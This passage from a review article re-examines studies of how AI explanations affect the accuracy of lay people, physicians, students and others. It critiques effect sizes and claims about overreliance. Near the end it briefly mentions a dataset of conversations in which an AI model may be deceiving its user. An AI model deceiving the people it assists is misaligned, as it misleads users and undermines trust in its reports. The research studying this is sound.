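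The study came out as a preprint in December 2025 and in Nature Medicine in August 2026. The figures below come from the preprint. The journal figures quoted in DHInsights' trade article *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match the preprint's.

### Two groups with different tasks

The lay people first learned the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The photographs were split evenly between melanomas and moles, and also between lighter and darker skin. The AI, an image classifier the researchers had trained, was right on ten photographs and wrong on two for every participant.

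The physicians had a much harder task. They typed in their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 cases, with suggestions from a list of 445 skin diseases. Most cases showed one of four conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease. A different classifier made the predictions and was right about 79% of the time.

Each participant saw one of four displays:

- the AI's answer and a confidence score;
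- the answer and a heat map;
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the AI's answer;
- written reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that diagnosis from the photograph in a few bullet points, listing only signs it was certain of. They acknowledge that these instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident.

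Half of the participants judged each photograph before they saw the AI's answer. The other half saw the answer first, then reconsidered with it hidden. Only the first half gave unaided answers, so the changes in accuracy below must come from them. If the groups were equal in size, that leaves about 78 lay people and 19 physicians per display.

### Lay people followed written reasons more

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI's help. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

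The table shows how far accuracy moved from people's own unaided answers, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Press accounts often attribute the bottom row's full 13% gain and 21% loss to written reasons. Most of both changes came from the AI's answer, because people who saw no explanation also gained 8.6 points and lost 14.6.

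Neither difference was statistically significant on its own (p = .18 and p = .11), but the effect of written reasons on accuracy differed significantly depending on whether the AI was right (p = .032). This would be expected if people simply followed the AI more, so it doesn't establish that they became worse at spotting its errors. Xu and colleagues do not list unaided accuracy separately for the photographs the AI got right and wrong. If it was about 70% on both, d' was 0.92 with the answer alone and 0.93 with written reasons. Other plausible values for unaided accuracy also give almost no difference, so the reasons probably lowered people's threshold for accepting the AI's answer without affecting how well they could tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

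By the break-even formula, written reasons beat the answer alone if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, which explains why written reasons led to the highest overall accuracy even though they hurt accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Their 2.9-point lead over the answer alone was not significant either (p = .10).

GPT-4V's reasons could mislead. For example, the classifier called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and someone who had just learned it from the tutorial would find it in the photograph. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ambiguous ones. Checking each sign against the photograph would therefore not have exposed many of the errors, because a harmless mole can have some of the same signs as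 a melanoma.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained about 11 points more from poor written reasons than from poor heat maps. The preprint's analysis compares poor written reasons with poor explanations of other kinds, and it detects no difference between poor and good written reasons. It therefore doesn't support the claim in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

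### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

With the AI's help, the share of physicians' first diagnoses that were correct rose by about 21 percentage points. The gain was largest when physicians saw only the AI's answer and confidence score (25.8 points) and smallest when they saw written reasons (17.7 points), but this difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points with any display.

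Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted wrong advice. In Zewe's article, Xu explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training. This explanation fits the results poorly, because without help the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. They had little information to work with, since they saw a photograph without a medical history.

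The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it couldn't fall much. If it was equally low on the cases the AI got wrong, copying the AI's wrong answer every time would have lowered it by 11.5 points, and copying it in a third of cases would have lowered it by less than 4. The lay people were choosing between two answers, so their accuracy could fall much further.

The answer format also affects whether accuracy can measure overreliance. Lay people had only two options, so their accuracy when the AI was wrong shows how often they followed it. Physicians' accuracy doesn't show this, because a physician could replace one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis and be no less accurate. Measuring their overreliance would require counting how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, but Xu and colleagues scored only whether their diagnoses were right. The preprint does include examples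 of physicians following the AI to a wrong answer.

The estimates are also imprecise because each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, which left fewer than 50 judgments of wrong predictions per display. The 95% interval for the effect of written reasons, compared with the answer alone, runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 15.

Physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. If they had always copied the AI's answer, about 79% of their first diagnoses would have been right, but with the AI's help, only about 33% were. The right diagnosis was among their three in about 60% of cases, so some physicians listed the AI's answer second or third. Rejecting so much good advice suggests that physicians had a high threshold for accepting the AI's answers, which could explain some of their resilience.

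### Medical students on the physicians' task

The best evidence that expertise helped comes from comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues counted how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning they were right only on cases where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the deferential share was about 7 points lower among physicians than among students (p = .037), and also 7 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = .005).

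However, this measure partly reflects diagnostic skill. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both of two cases where the AI was wrong, and would then usually count as deferential. A more skilled physician would avoid that label more often without being any more sceptical of the AI.

The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Whether people were labelled deferential depended on only two of the 12 photographs. If deferential people's first answers to those two were right 40 percentage points less often, that alone would produce the whole gap.

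In the preprint, people with 10 to 20 years' clinical experience were less deferential than those with one to three years, but people with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 were not detectably different from the one-to-three-year group. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study from Xu's department at Columbia University, describes resilience as increasing directly with clinical experience, a steady trend that the preprint does not show.

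### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who see the AI's answer before forming their own might defer to it more. Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and doctors when the AI was wrong.

The statistical tests are less clear. Among lay people, the deferential share was on average 8 points higher when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not significant for any display (p between .07 and .17). Among physicians who saw written reasons, the share was 19 points higher, or 12 points after adjusting for other differences between the groups (p = .15). Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders in either group.

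Equal overall accuracy doesn't rule out a harmful effect, because the AI was wrong on only two of the lay people's 12 photographs. If accuracy on those two fell by 8 points, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.3 points, which is well within the margin of error. People might also have followed more of the AI's correct answers, which would offset the loss. The two groups also gave their final answers under different conditions, because people who saw the AI's answer first could no longer see it when they gave their final answer.

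Both Columbia DBMI and MIT News present thinking before consulting the AI as a safeguard. It is easy to do and may well help, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does. The next study suggests that an independent first diagnosis offers limited protection.

### Students who started with the right diagnosis

Medical students in their clinical years know enough to judge many cases but have little experience. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues recruited 257 of these students in China and gave each one 15 written cases with five possible diagnoses per case. Students divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT, and then divided the points again. They earned more when they gave the right diagnosis a higher probability. The advice was right about 73% of the time, and half of the students also saw clinical reasons for it.

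Explanations helped when the advice was right and hurt when it was wrong, but the paper gives three different sizes for the effect:

| Where the figures appear | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | +4.3 | −4.6 |
| Main table | +6.3 | −4.9 |
| Text beside the table | +6.0 | −4.4 |

These are changes, in percentage points, in the average probability students gave the right diagnosis, compared with advice without an explanation. Khanna and colleagues report an overall gain of 3.2 points. The figures in the text produce that total and those in the main table come close, but those in the abstract would produce a gain of only about 1.9. The direction is the same in all three, and the break-even point is between 42% and 52%, well below the AI's accuracy.

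The effect of an explanation depended heavily on whether the student's first diagnosis was right. The next table shows the average probability given to the right diagnosis.

| First diagnosis | Advice | Before advice | After advice alone | After advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
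| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who began with the right diagnosis and then received wrong advice lost 44 points from the advice alone and another 14 from the explanation. They lost most of their confidence in their diagnosis even though they had committed to it before seeing the advice, a step often recommended for safety.

Students who were already wrong lost only 1.3 points when an explanation accompanied wrong advice, because their accuracy could hardly fall further. This small loss doesn't show that they resisted the AI's mistakes. The physicians in the dermatology study were also already wrong in most of their cases, so their stable accuracy may not show resistance either.

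In their introduction, Khanna and colleagues attribute the largest harm to uncertain students and suggest that confident ones were barely affected. But the 14-point loss they cite is the one in the table, which is for students whose first diagnosis was right. Although a correct diagnosis doesn't imply confidence, these students had given theirs about 80% on average, so they were hardly undecided.

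People with partial expertise therefore seem able to reach some correct answers but not to defend them against wrong advice. The students knew enough to reach the right diagnosis in roughly a third of the cases where the AI was wrong, but apparently not enough to recognize that a plausible argument for another diagnosis was mistaken. Lay people know less to begin with, so wrong AI advice may reduce their accuracy less on a task like this.

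Explanations of wrong advice reduced students' accuracy even when the AI expressed uncertainty. The drop was 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommended diagnosis and 6.6 points for those who saw probabilities for several. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a coherent explanation makes an uncertain prediction seem more definite. A simpler reason is that students who saw probabilities had more accuracy to lose, because without an explanation they gave the right diagnosis 18.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single diagnosis.

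### Psychiatrists choosing antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested 220 clinicians in the United States, who had much more relevant experience. Of these, 195 were psychiatrists, and most of the 220 had been prescribing antidepressants for at least seven years. They chose drugs for invented patients with depression, sometimes after seeing a recommendation that the researchers had made up. Two thirds of the recommendations were right. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1), and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose.

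Clinicians on their own scored 0.357 on average. The feature-based explanations listed four aspects of the patient's history that contributed to the recommendation. Another kind gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. A placebo explanation mentioned only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
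|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When recommendations were right, explanations made no detectable difference. Wrong recommendations lowered scores on average, and the drop from the unaided score was significant when they came with feature-based explanations (p = .004). Jacobs and colleagues did not find that scores were significantly lower with these explanations than with wrong recommendations alone. The two scores differ by only 0.036, and their margins of error overlap widely. The result is good evidence that wrong advice can lower experienced clinicians' scores, but weak evidence that the explanations caused the drop.

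When the recommendation was wrong, scores were highest with explanations that gave prescribing rules, but the difference between the two kinds of explanation was not significant. A psychiatrist can check a prescribing rule against the patient's history and the recommended drug, while a list of influential features gives them less to check. This fits the maze studies, where explanations helped when people could check them easily.

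These clinicians were not easily persuaded. Correct recommendations raised their average score only to 0.384, not significantly above their unaided score, although the simulated AI alone would have scored 0.667. Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% of those who were extremely familiar with it. Greater familiarity also went with slightly lower scores, so scepticism didn't make clinicians more accurate. The low unaided score also raises doubts about the scoring standard, because experienced psychiatrists often chose drugs that the five specialists had not rated best.

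So medical training doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice, and doctors who resist wrong advice may also be rejecting correct advice. A fairer test of expertise would give lay people, students and physicians the same two-option task, include wrong predictions on cases that each group usually gets right without help, and record how often people adopt the AI's answer.

Specialists can still benefit from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = .013), with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The two averages combine cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so they could hide a drop in accuracy when it was wrong. Spitzer,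 Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats of written explanation among doctors reading medical scans. One was the step-by-step reasoning that the next section discusses.

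## Radiology, where the explanation itself may be wrong

An AI can support a wrong diagnosis with a true observation, as GPT-4V did for the uneven mole in the dermatology study, or justify a right diagnosis with something that isn't in the image. Most experiments on explanations record only whether the prediction was correct, but a few, mainly in radiology and image classification, also record whether the explanation was correct.

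### Four combinations

Suppose an AI reads a chest X-ray with a hazy patch at the base of the right lung and predicts pneumonia. The patch may really be pneumonia, or it may be a collapsed part of the lung, which can look much the same. The explanation may point to the patch, or it may describe a patch at the top of the left lung, where the X-ray is clear. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, have a name for each combination:

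| | Explanation true: patch at the base of the right lung | Explanation false: patch at the top of the left lung |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right: the patient has pneumonia | Convincing | Confusing |
| Prediction wrong: part of the lung has collapsed | Misleading | Revealing |

A doctor can check whether the explanation is true by comparing it with the X-ray, but this doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. If they accept the prediction whenever the explanation is true and reject it whenever the explanation is false, they will be right in the convincing case, where a correct prediction has a true explanation, and in the revealing case, where a wrong prediction has a false one. They will be wrong in the other two cases. As with contradictions in chatbot answers, checking therefore helps only if false explanations accompany wrong predictions more often than correct ones.

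"Correct" here means true of the patient. Many computer scientists instead use the word to mean how closely an explanation reflects what the model actually did, which they also call faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way. If a model predicts pneumonia because of a hospital label in the corner of the X-ray, a heat map highlighting the label is faithful but gives no information about the lungs. A sentence describing a real hazy patch in the lung would be true but unfaithful, because the model didn't rely on the patch.

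### Chest X-rays with text, heat maps or both

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. Each X-ray came with some information about the patient and a finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present. They saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers presented the four displays as four different AIs, although all of them used the same image classifier. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they described locations and sizes much as a radiologist would.

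The AI was right on 70% of the cases. Three experienced radiologists had judged whether each finding was present and scored how much of each explanation was clinically correct, from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues chose cases that spread these scores as evenly as possible, then split the explanations at the median into better and worse ones. Because they did not alter any explanations, an X-ray where the AI was wrong but its explanation scored well may have been harder to read, so the fairest comparisons are between displays on similar images.

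Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. When the AI was wrong, people were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. Text was worse than no explanation in the misleading cases, where people agreed with the AI's mistake about 10 points more often after reading a fairly accurate text.

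In the confusing cases, where the AI was right but its explanation was bad, people were 6.6 points more accurate with text alone than with a heat map, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both together. They seem to have tolerated bad text more readily than a bad heat map, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone and 63.8% on average with the other displays.

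People who agreed that a finding was there were most likely to call it definite in the convincing cases. In the revealing cases, people who correctly rejected the AI's suggestion rated the heat map as more useful when radiologists had scored it lower. They apparently took a coloured patch in a senseless place as a sign that something was wrong. Ratings of the text showed no such pattern.

### What the heat map added to the text

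Adding a heat map to the text helped people catch wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so the heat map can't have helped equally when the AI was right. If an AI is right 70% of the time, losing about 3 points of accuracy on right suggestions would cancel a gain of 7.3 points on wrong ones.

The combined display did have a clear advantage when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the prediction, that is, in the convincing and revealing cases together. People were right about 84% of the time with both, compared with 79% with heat maps, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with text. This advantage survived a correction for the number of tests, while some of the study's other effects did not. (Another passage in the paper puts the gain from the combined display at 4.3 points instead of 6.3, without explaining the difference.)

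Kayser and colleagues call these explanations "insightful", but only someone who already knows the right diagnosis can identify them. In these cases the quality of the explanation indicates the right decision, so people who pay attention to quality will do better on them and worse on the others. In the confusing and misleading cases together, accuracy was 3.9 points lower with the combined display than with no explanation (p = .06), and 4.9 points lower with heat maps.

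If the combined display gains 6.3 points when explanation and prediction match and loses 3.9 when they don't, it helps overall when they match in more than about 38% of cases. Real systems may well meet that threshold, because wrong suggestions in this study generally came with much less accurate explanations, but a developer would have to measure it. A better text generator could make matches less frequent by writing accurate descriptions of the X-ray in support of wrong diagnoses.

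People's preferences would have been a poor guide to these results. They liked text most and heat maps least, and they thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, although it was equally accurate with both.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Specialists might be harder to mislead with text. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 published cases to 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

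Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than those with the plain answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those with the list (3.2 to 16.3). Neither the plain answer nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with no AI.

The researchers asked GPT-4 for a new diagnosis for each format, so the formats differed in their diagnoses as well as their reasoning. In one case, a woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and more masses in her liver. The right answer was uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the eye. In the step-by-step version, GPT-4 concluded that she had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. In the list version, it put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma.

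The plain answer also included more than a prediction. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version, and in the published example it gives reasons for the diagnosis.

The table shows how often GPT-4 was right and how often radiologists gave its diagnosis, or the first one on the list.

| | Plain answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
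| Right diagnosis followed, explanation correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis followed, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

### Did the reasoning help radiologists correct errors?

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when the LLM gave step-by-step reasoning and about 28% when it gave a plain answer. This comparison doesn't support the paper's claim that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors in LLM predictions".

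The advantage came from the cases GPT-4 got right. The percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists reached the right answer by agreeing with GPT-4 in about 67% of all cases with the plain answer and 74% with the step-by-step reasoning. That difference is as large as the whole 7.2-point advantage. Roughly 4.5 points of it came from GPT-4 being right on one more case out of 20, and the rest from radiologists accepting right diagnoses slightly more often. With the reasoning, GPT-4 made four errors instead of five. Radiologists may have corrected a slightly larger share of them, but this added almost nothing to the total.

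The researchers ran two further analyses to account for the difference in GPT-4's accuracy. The first controlled statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain answer (P = .016). This suggests that GPT-4's extra right answer doesn't fully account for the advantage, but it doesn't show whether radiologists were better at accepting right diagnoses or at correcting wrong ones. The second analysis included only cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists' accuracy was 89.6% with the plain answer, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the list, and reasoning had no significant effect. Accuracy that high suggests that GPT-4 was right on nearly all of these cases, so they provide little evidence about correcting errors.

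The claim fits the results for the list better, since radiologists followed most of its wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth. This seems to conflict with the bird and fact-checking experiments, where seeing alternatives made people harder to convince. But GPT-4 ranked the options and, in the published example, gave reasons why the first fitted best and the others less well. That is closer to a one-sided case than to two competing arguments. The list also had seven wrong first choices, while the step-by-step version had four wrong diagnoses, and the extra errors may have been easier to believe.

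Even against the list, these figures show only how often radiologists rejected a wrong diagnosis, not how often they then typed the right one.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. Either they didn't notice the errors or they were already confident of the diagnosis. Following a correct diagnosis despite a flawed explanation didn't lower their scores in this experiment, because an answer counted as correct whatever the reason for it.

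### Bird explanations that fit the prediction or contradict it

In these X-ray and radiology studies, the correctness of the explanation varied by case. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) controlled this in *Imperfections of XAI* by sorting an AI's explanations of bird photographs into correct and incorrect ones. Each of their 136 participants identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's help. The 12 included three birds for each combination of correct or incorrect prediction and correct or incorrect explanation.

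Some participants read a written description and others saw three example photographs. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if the AI had named the wrong one. For example, if the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, three photographs of orange-crowned warblers would be a "correct" explanation. One of the "incorrect" explanations for this same mistake showed three Tennessee warblers, which revealed the right answer.

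A short quiz separated 83 experienced birdwatchers from 53 less experienced people. When experienced birdwatchers who saw photographs had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not fit the AI's prediction, but only 29% of the time if they did (p < .001). Seeing three matching pictures of the wrong species evidently persuaded many of them to change their answer. With written descriptions, the difference was 9 percentage points in the other direction.

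Photographs that contradicted a correct prediction also did harm. Less experienced people who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 26 percentage points less often than when the photographs matched the prediction. With written descriptions, the difference was only 3 points. In the X-ray results, people also responded less to the quality of text than to the quality of pictures. A birdwatcher can see at a glance that three photographs show different birds, but a description that wrongly mentions a grey head reads as fluently as an accurate one.

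The effects on overall accuracy partly cancelled out, and Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect of explanation correctness on final accuracy across all participants. Less experienced people got fewer birds right with incorrect photographs (37%) than with correct ones (49%), probably because they had few right answers of their own to give up when a good explanation supported a wrong prediction. The researchers used a significance threshold of p < .1, twice the usual one, but the main results for birdwatchers and photographs don't depend on that.

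### Right answers learned for the wrong reasons

An explanation can leave people with a false idea that lasts after they stop using the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who had to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Participants judged six photographs alone, then 12 with the help assigned to their group, then six more alone. The AI's answers were always right, but for one group the researchers had GPT-4o write explanations that didn't fit the answer, for example by attributing a Georgian building's style to its strong vertical lines and geometric forms.

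| Accuracy | Answer only | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, before | 51.7% | 58.8% | 52.1% |
| With the AI | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Alone, afterwards | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |

A fourth group, which never had any help, scored 60.8% in the middle stage and 51.3% at the end.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impaired what people could later do alone, but the evidence is weak. People who had read wrong explanations scored 9 points lower at the end than those who had read correct ones, but the p-value was .085 after correction for multiple tests, even with a one-sided test. The group with correct explanations had also started about 7 points ahead. From the first stage to the last, accuracy rose by 13.7 points with correct explanations, 13.7 with the answer only and 11.2 with wrong explanations, and these gains did not differ significantly.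 People with wrong explanations still learned something, perhaps from seeing 12 photographs labelled with the right style, or from the style descriptions they could open while they had the AI's help.

The harm is clearer in how participants described each style in their own words at the end. A language model graded these descriptions. Participants who had read wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the answers (p = .046) and 60.0% for those who had read correct explanations (p = .104). Wrong explanations seem to have left people less able to describe the styles than no explanations did.

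Scoring only the answers people gave with the AI's help would not have revealed this. With that help, people shown wrong explanations were right 86.0% of the time and people shown only the AI's answer were right 87.9% of the time, a difference well within chance. Because the AI was always right, anyone who copied its answers scored perfectly, even if they had just learned that geometric forms are a sign of Georgian architecture. That belief can lead them to misidentify an Art Deco building when they no longer have the AI's help.

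Baer and colleagues also found that some people could predict an AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Their 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. To vary the faithfulness of the explanations, the researchers highlighted 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that determined the AI's answer. Participants' predictions were less accurate at 70% than at 100%, but no less accurate at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

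In medicine, the explanation can matter as much as the diagnosis. If an AI correctly diagnoses pneumonia but gives the wrong location, a doctor who accepts both may write the wrong lung into the report. Researchers who score only whether the doctor correctly identified pneumonia would count that as a success.

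## Why the effect changes with the task

Written reasoning made people worse at rejecting wrong verdicts on chatbot sentences, while a highlighted path made them much better at rejecting wrong routes through a maze. The table compares the main results, showing how many percentage points the share of correct decisions changed when people saw the explanation.

| Task | Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Comparison group |
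|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices | Written reasons | +4.7 | −2.3 | Prediction alone |
| Beer reviews | Highlighted words | Higher | Lower | Prediction and confidence score |
| Large mazes | Highlighted path | Not reported | About 40 points less overreliance | Prediction alone |
| Visual puzzles | Reasons for one option | At least +6 | Lower | Prediction alone |
| Law-school questions | Text about all four options | +26.7 | +20.0 | Prediction alone |
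| Chatbot sentences | Evidence and reasoning | About +8 | About −12 | Prediction alone |
| Surprising facts | Written explanation | +11.0 | −4.6 | Prediction alone |
| Surprising facts | Source links | +6.2 | +10.0 | Prediction alone |
| Bird photographs | Boxes around matching parts | −4 | +12 | Prediction alone |
| Medical students' cases | Clinical reasons | +6.3 | −4.9 | Prediction alone |
| Radiologists' scans | Step-by-step reasoning | About +3 | About −2 | Shorter AI answer |
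| Moles, lay people | Written reasons | +4.8 | −6.5 | Prediction and confidence score |
| Moles, lay people | Prediction with written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | Unaided people |
| Wikipedia claims | Verdict with explanation | +26 | −14 | Unaided people |
| Chatbot sentences | Evidence without a verdict | About +9 | About +2 | Unaided people |

(The medical students' figures are changes in the average probability they gave the right diagnosis. The radiologists' figures are changes in how often they accepted right diagnoses and rejected wrong ones.)

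The last three rows compare people who had help from an AI with people who had none. Where the help included a prediction, those rows combine the prediction's effect with the explanation's. A theory of explanations has to fit the other twelve rows. In most of those, explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. The boxes on bird photographs did the opposite, and source links and the law-school texts helped in both cases.

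### Persuasion

The simplest account is that an explanation makes people more willing to agree with the AI, whatever it predicts, without changing their ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This account predicts a gain when the AI is right, a loss when it is wrong, and the size of that loss.

On the chatbot sentences, people who saw only the verdict accepted about 80% of correct verdicts and 45% of wrong ones. Adding evidence and reasoning raised acceptance of correct verdicts to 88%, a shift of 0.33 standard deviations on the bell curve. The same shift would raise acceptance of wrong verdicts to 58%, so accuracy on them should fall by 13 points, and it fell by about 12. The same calculation is possible for three other experiments.

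| | Gain when the AI was right | Loss predicted from a lower threshold alone | Loss observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sentences | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Moles, lay people | 4.8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Used-car prices | 4.7 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Surprising facts | 11 | 8.5 | 4.6 |

(The figure for moles assumes that unaided people were right about 70% of the time both on the photographs the AI got right and on those it got wrong.)

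Persuasion alone closely explains the results of the first two experiments. In the other two, people lost about half as much as expected from persuasion alone, so the explanations may also have helped a few of them notice errors. But the margins of error in those two experiments are wide enough to include the expected losses.

A change in people's threshold for accepting the model's answer can also explain the bird photograph results, if explanations can make people less willing to accept an answer, as boxes drawn around patches of background apparently did. It can't explain the results for the law-school texts and source links, because these improved accuracy both when the model was right and when it was wrong, and a change of threshold can't do both.

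### Job applicants with scores that were too low

Reasons can persuade people even when contrary evidence is on the same page. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV, saw a suitability score from an algorithm and then gave their own score from 0 to 100. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate, judged against ratings by six graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low.

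Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as the final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the researchers lowered the bars as well. For example, one applicant's CV listed an above-average grade, but the chart showed a strongly negative bar for it. The researchers expected participants to compare the chart with the CV, notice the mismatch and become suspicious of the score.

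People who saw explanatory charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who saw only the scores (p = .006). The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, by a rough conversion. The charts made no detectable difference for accurate scores. People with charts were no more likely to say that an inaccurate score had surprised them, but they rated their understanding of the algorithm higher (3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 without charts).

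Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may take an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy, whatever the explanation contains, and may examine a score less when they feel they understand it. Participants' behaviour changed, but they reported almost the same trust in inaccurate scores with and without charts. The comparison was exploratory, because the researchers had predicted a different effect.

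It might seem that explanations persuade people only when the AI is wrong, but a uniform effect could produce the same result. Suppose people average the algorithm's score with their own, giving the algorithm a weight of w. The distance between their final rating and the algorithm's score is then

distance = (1 − w) × |own rating − algorithm's score|

An explanation that raises w shortens every distance by the same proportion. People ended up an average of 14.7 points from accurate scores and 26.9 points from inaccurate ones. A 10% reduction would therefore move people about 1.5 points closer to accurate scores, which an experiment could easily miss, and about 2.7 points closer to inaccurate ones.

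### Effort

According to the cost-benefit account from the maze studies, people check an AI's answer when checking takes little effort compared with what they stand to gain. An explanation that is easy to check should therefore reduce overreliance, and one that is too laborious to check should have no effect. As predicted, highlighted paths reduced overreliance and written directions did not.

The second prediction fails for the chatbot sentences, where reasoning that was hard to check still led people to make more mistakes when the verdict was wrong. Many people also missed errors that were easy to check, such as the one about Brazil's population.

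Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied the effort of checking across a much wider range of questions. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including long stories, graduate-level science, web research and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. When GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence on a question, participants saw its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. The researchers compared their accuracy on 122 of these questions with that of unaided people.

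| GPT-5-mini's top answer | Unaided people | With two suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

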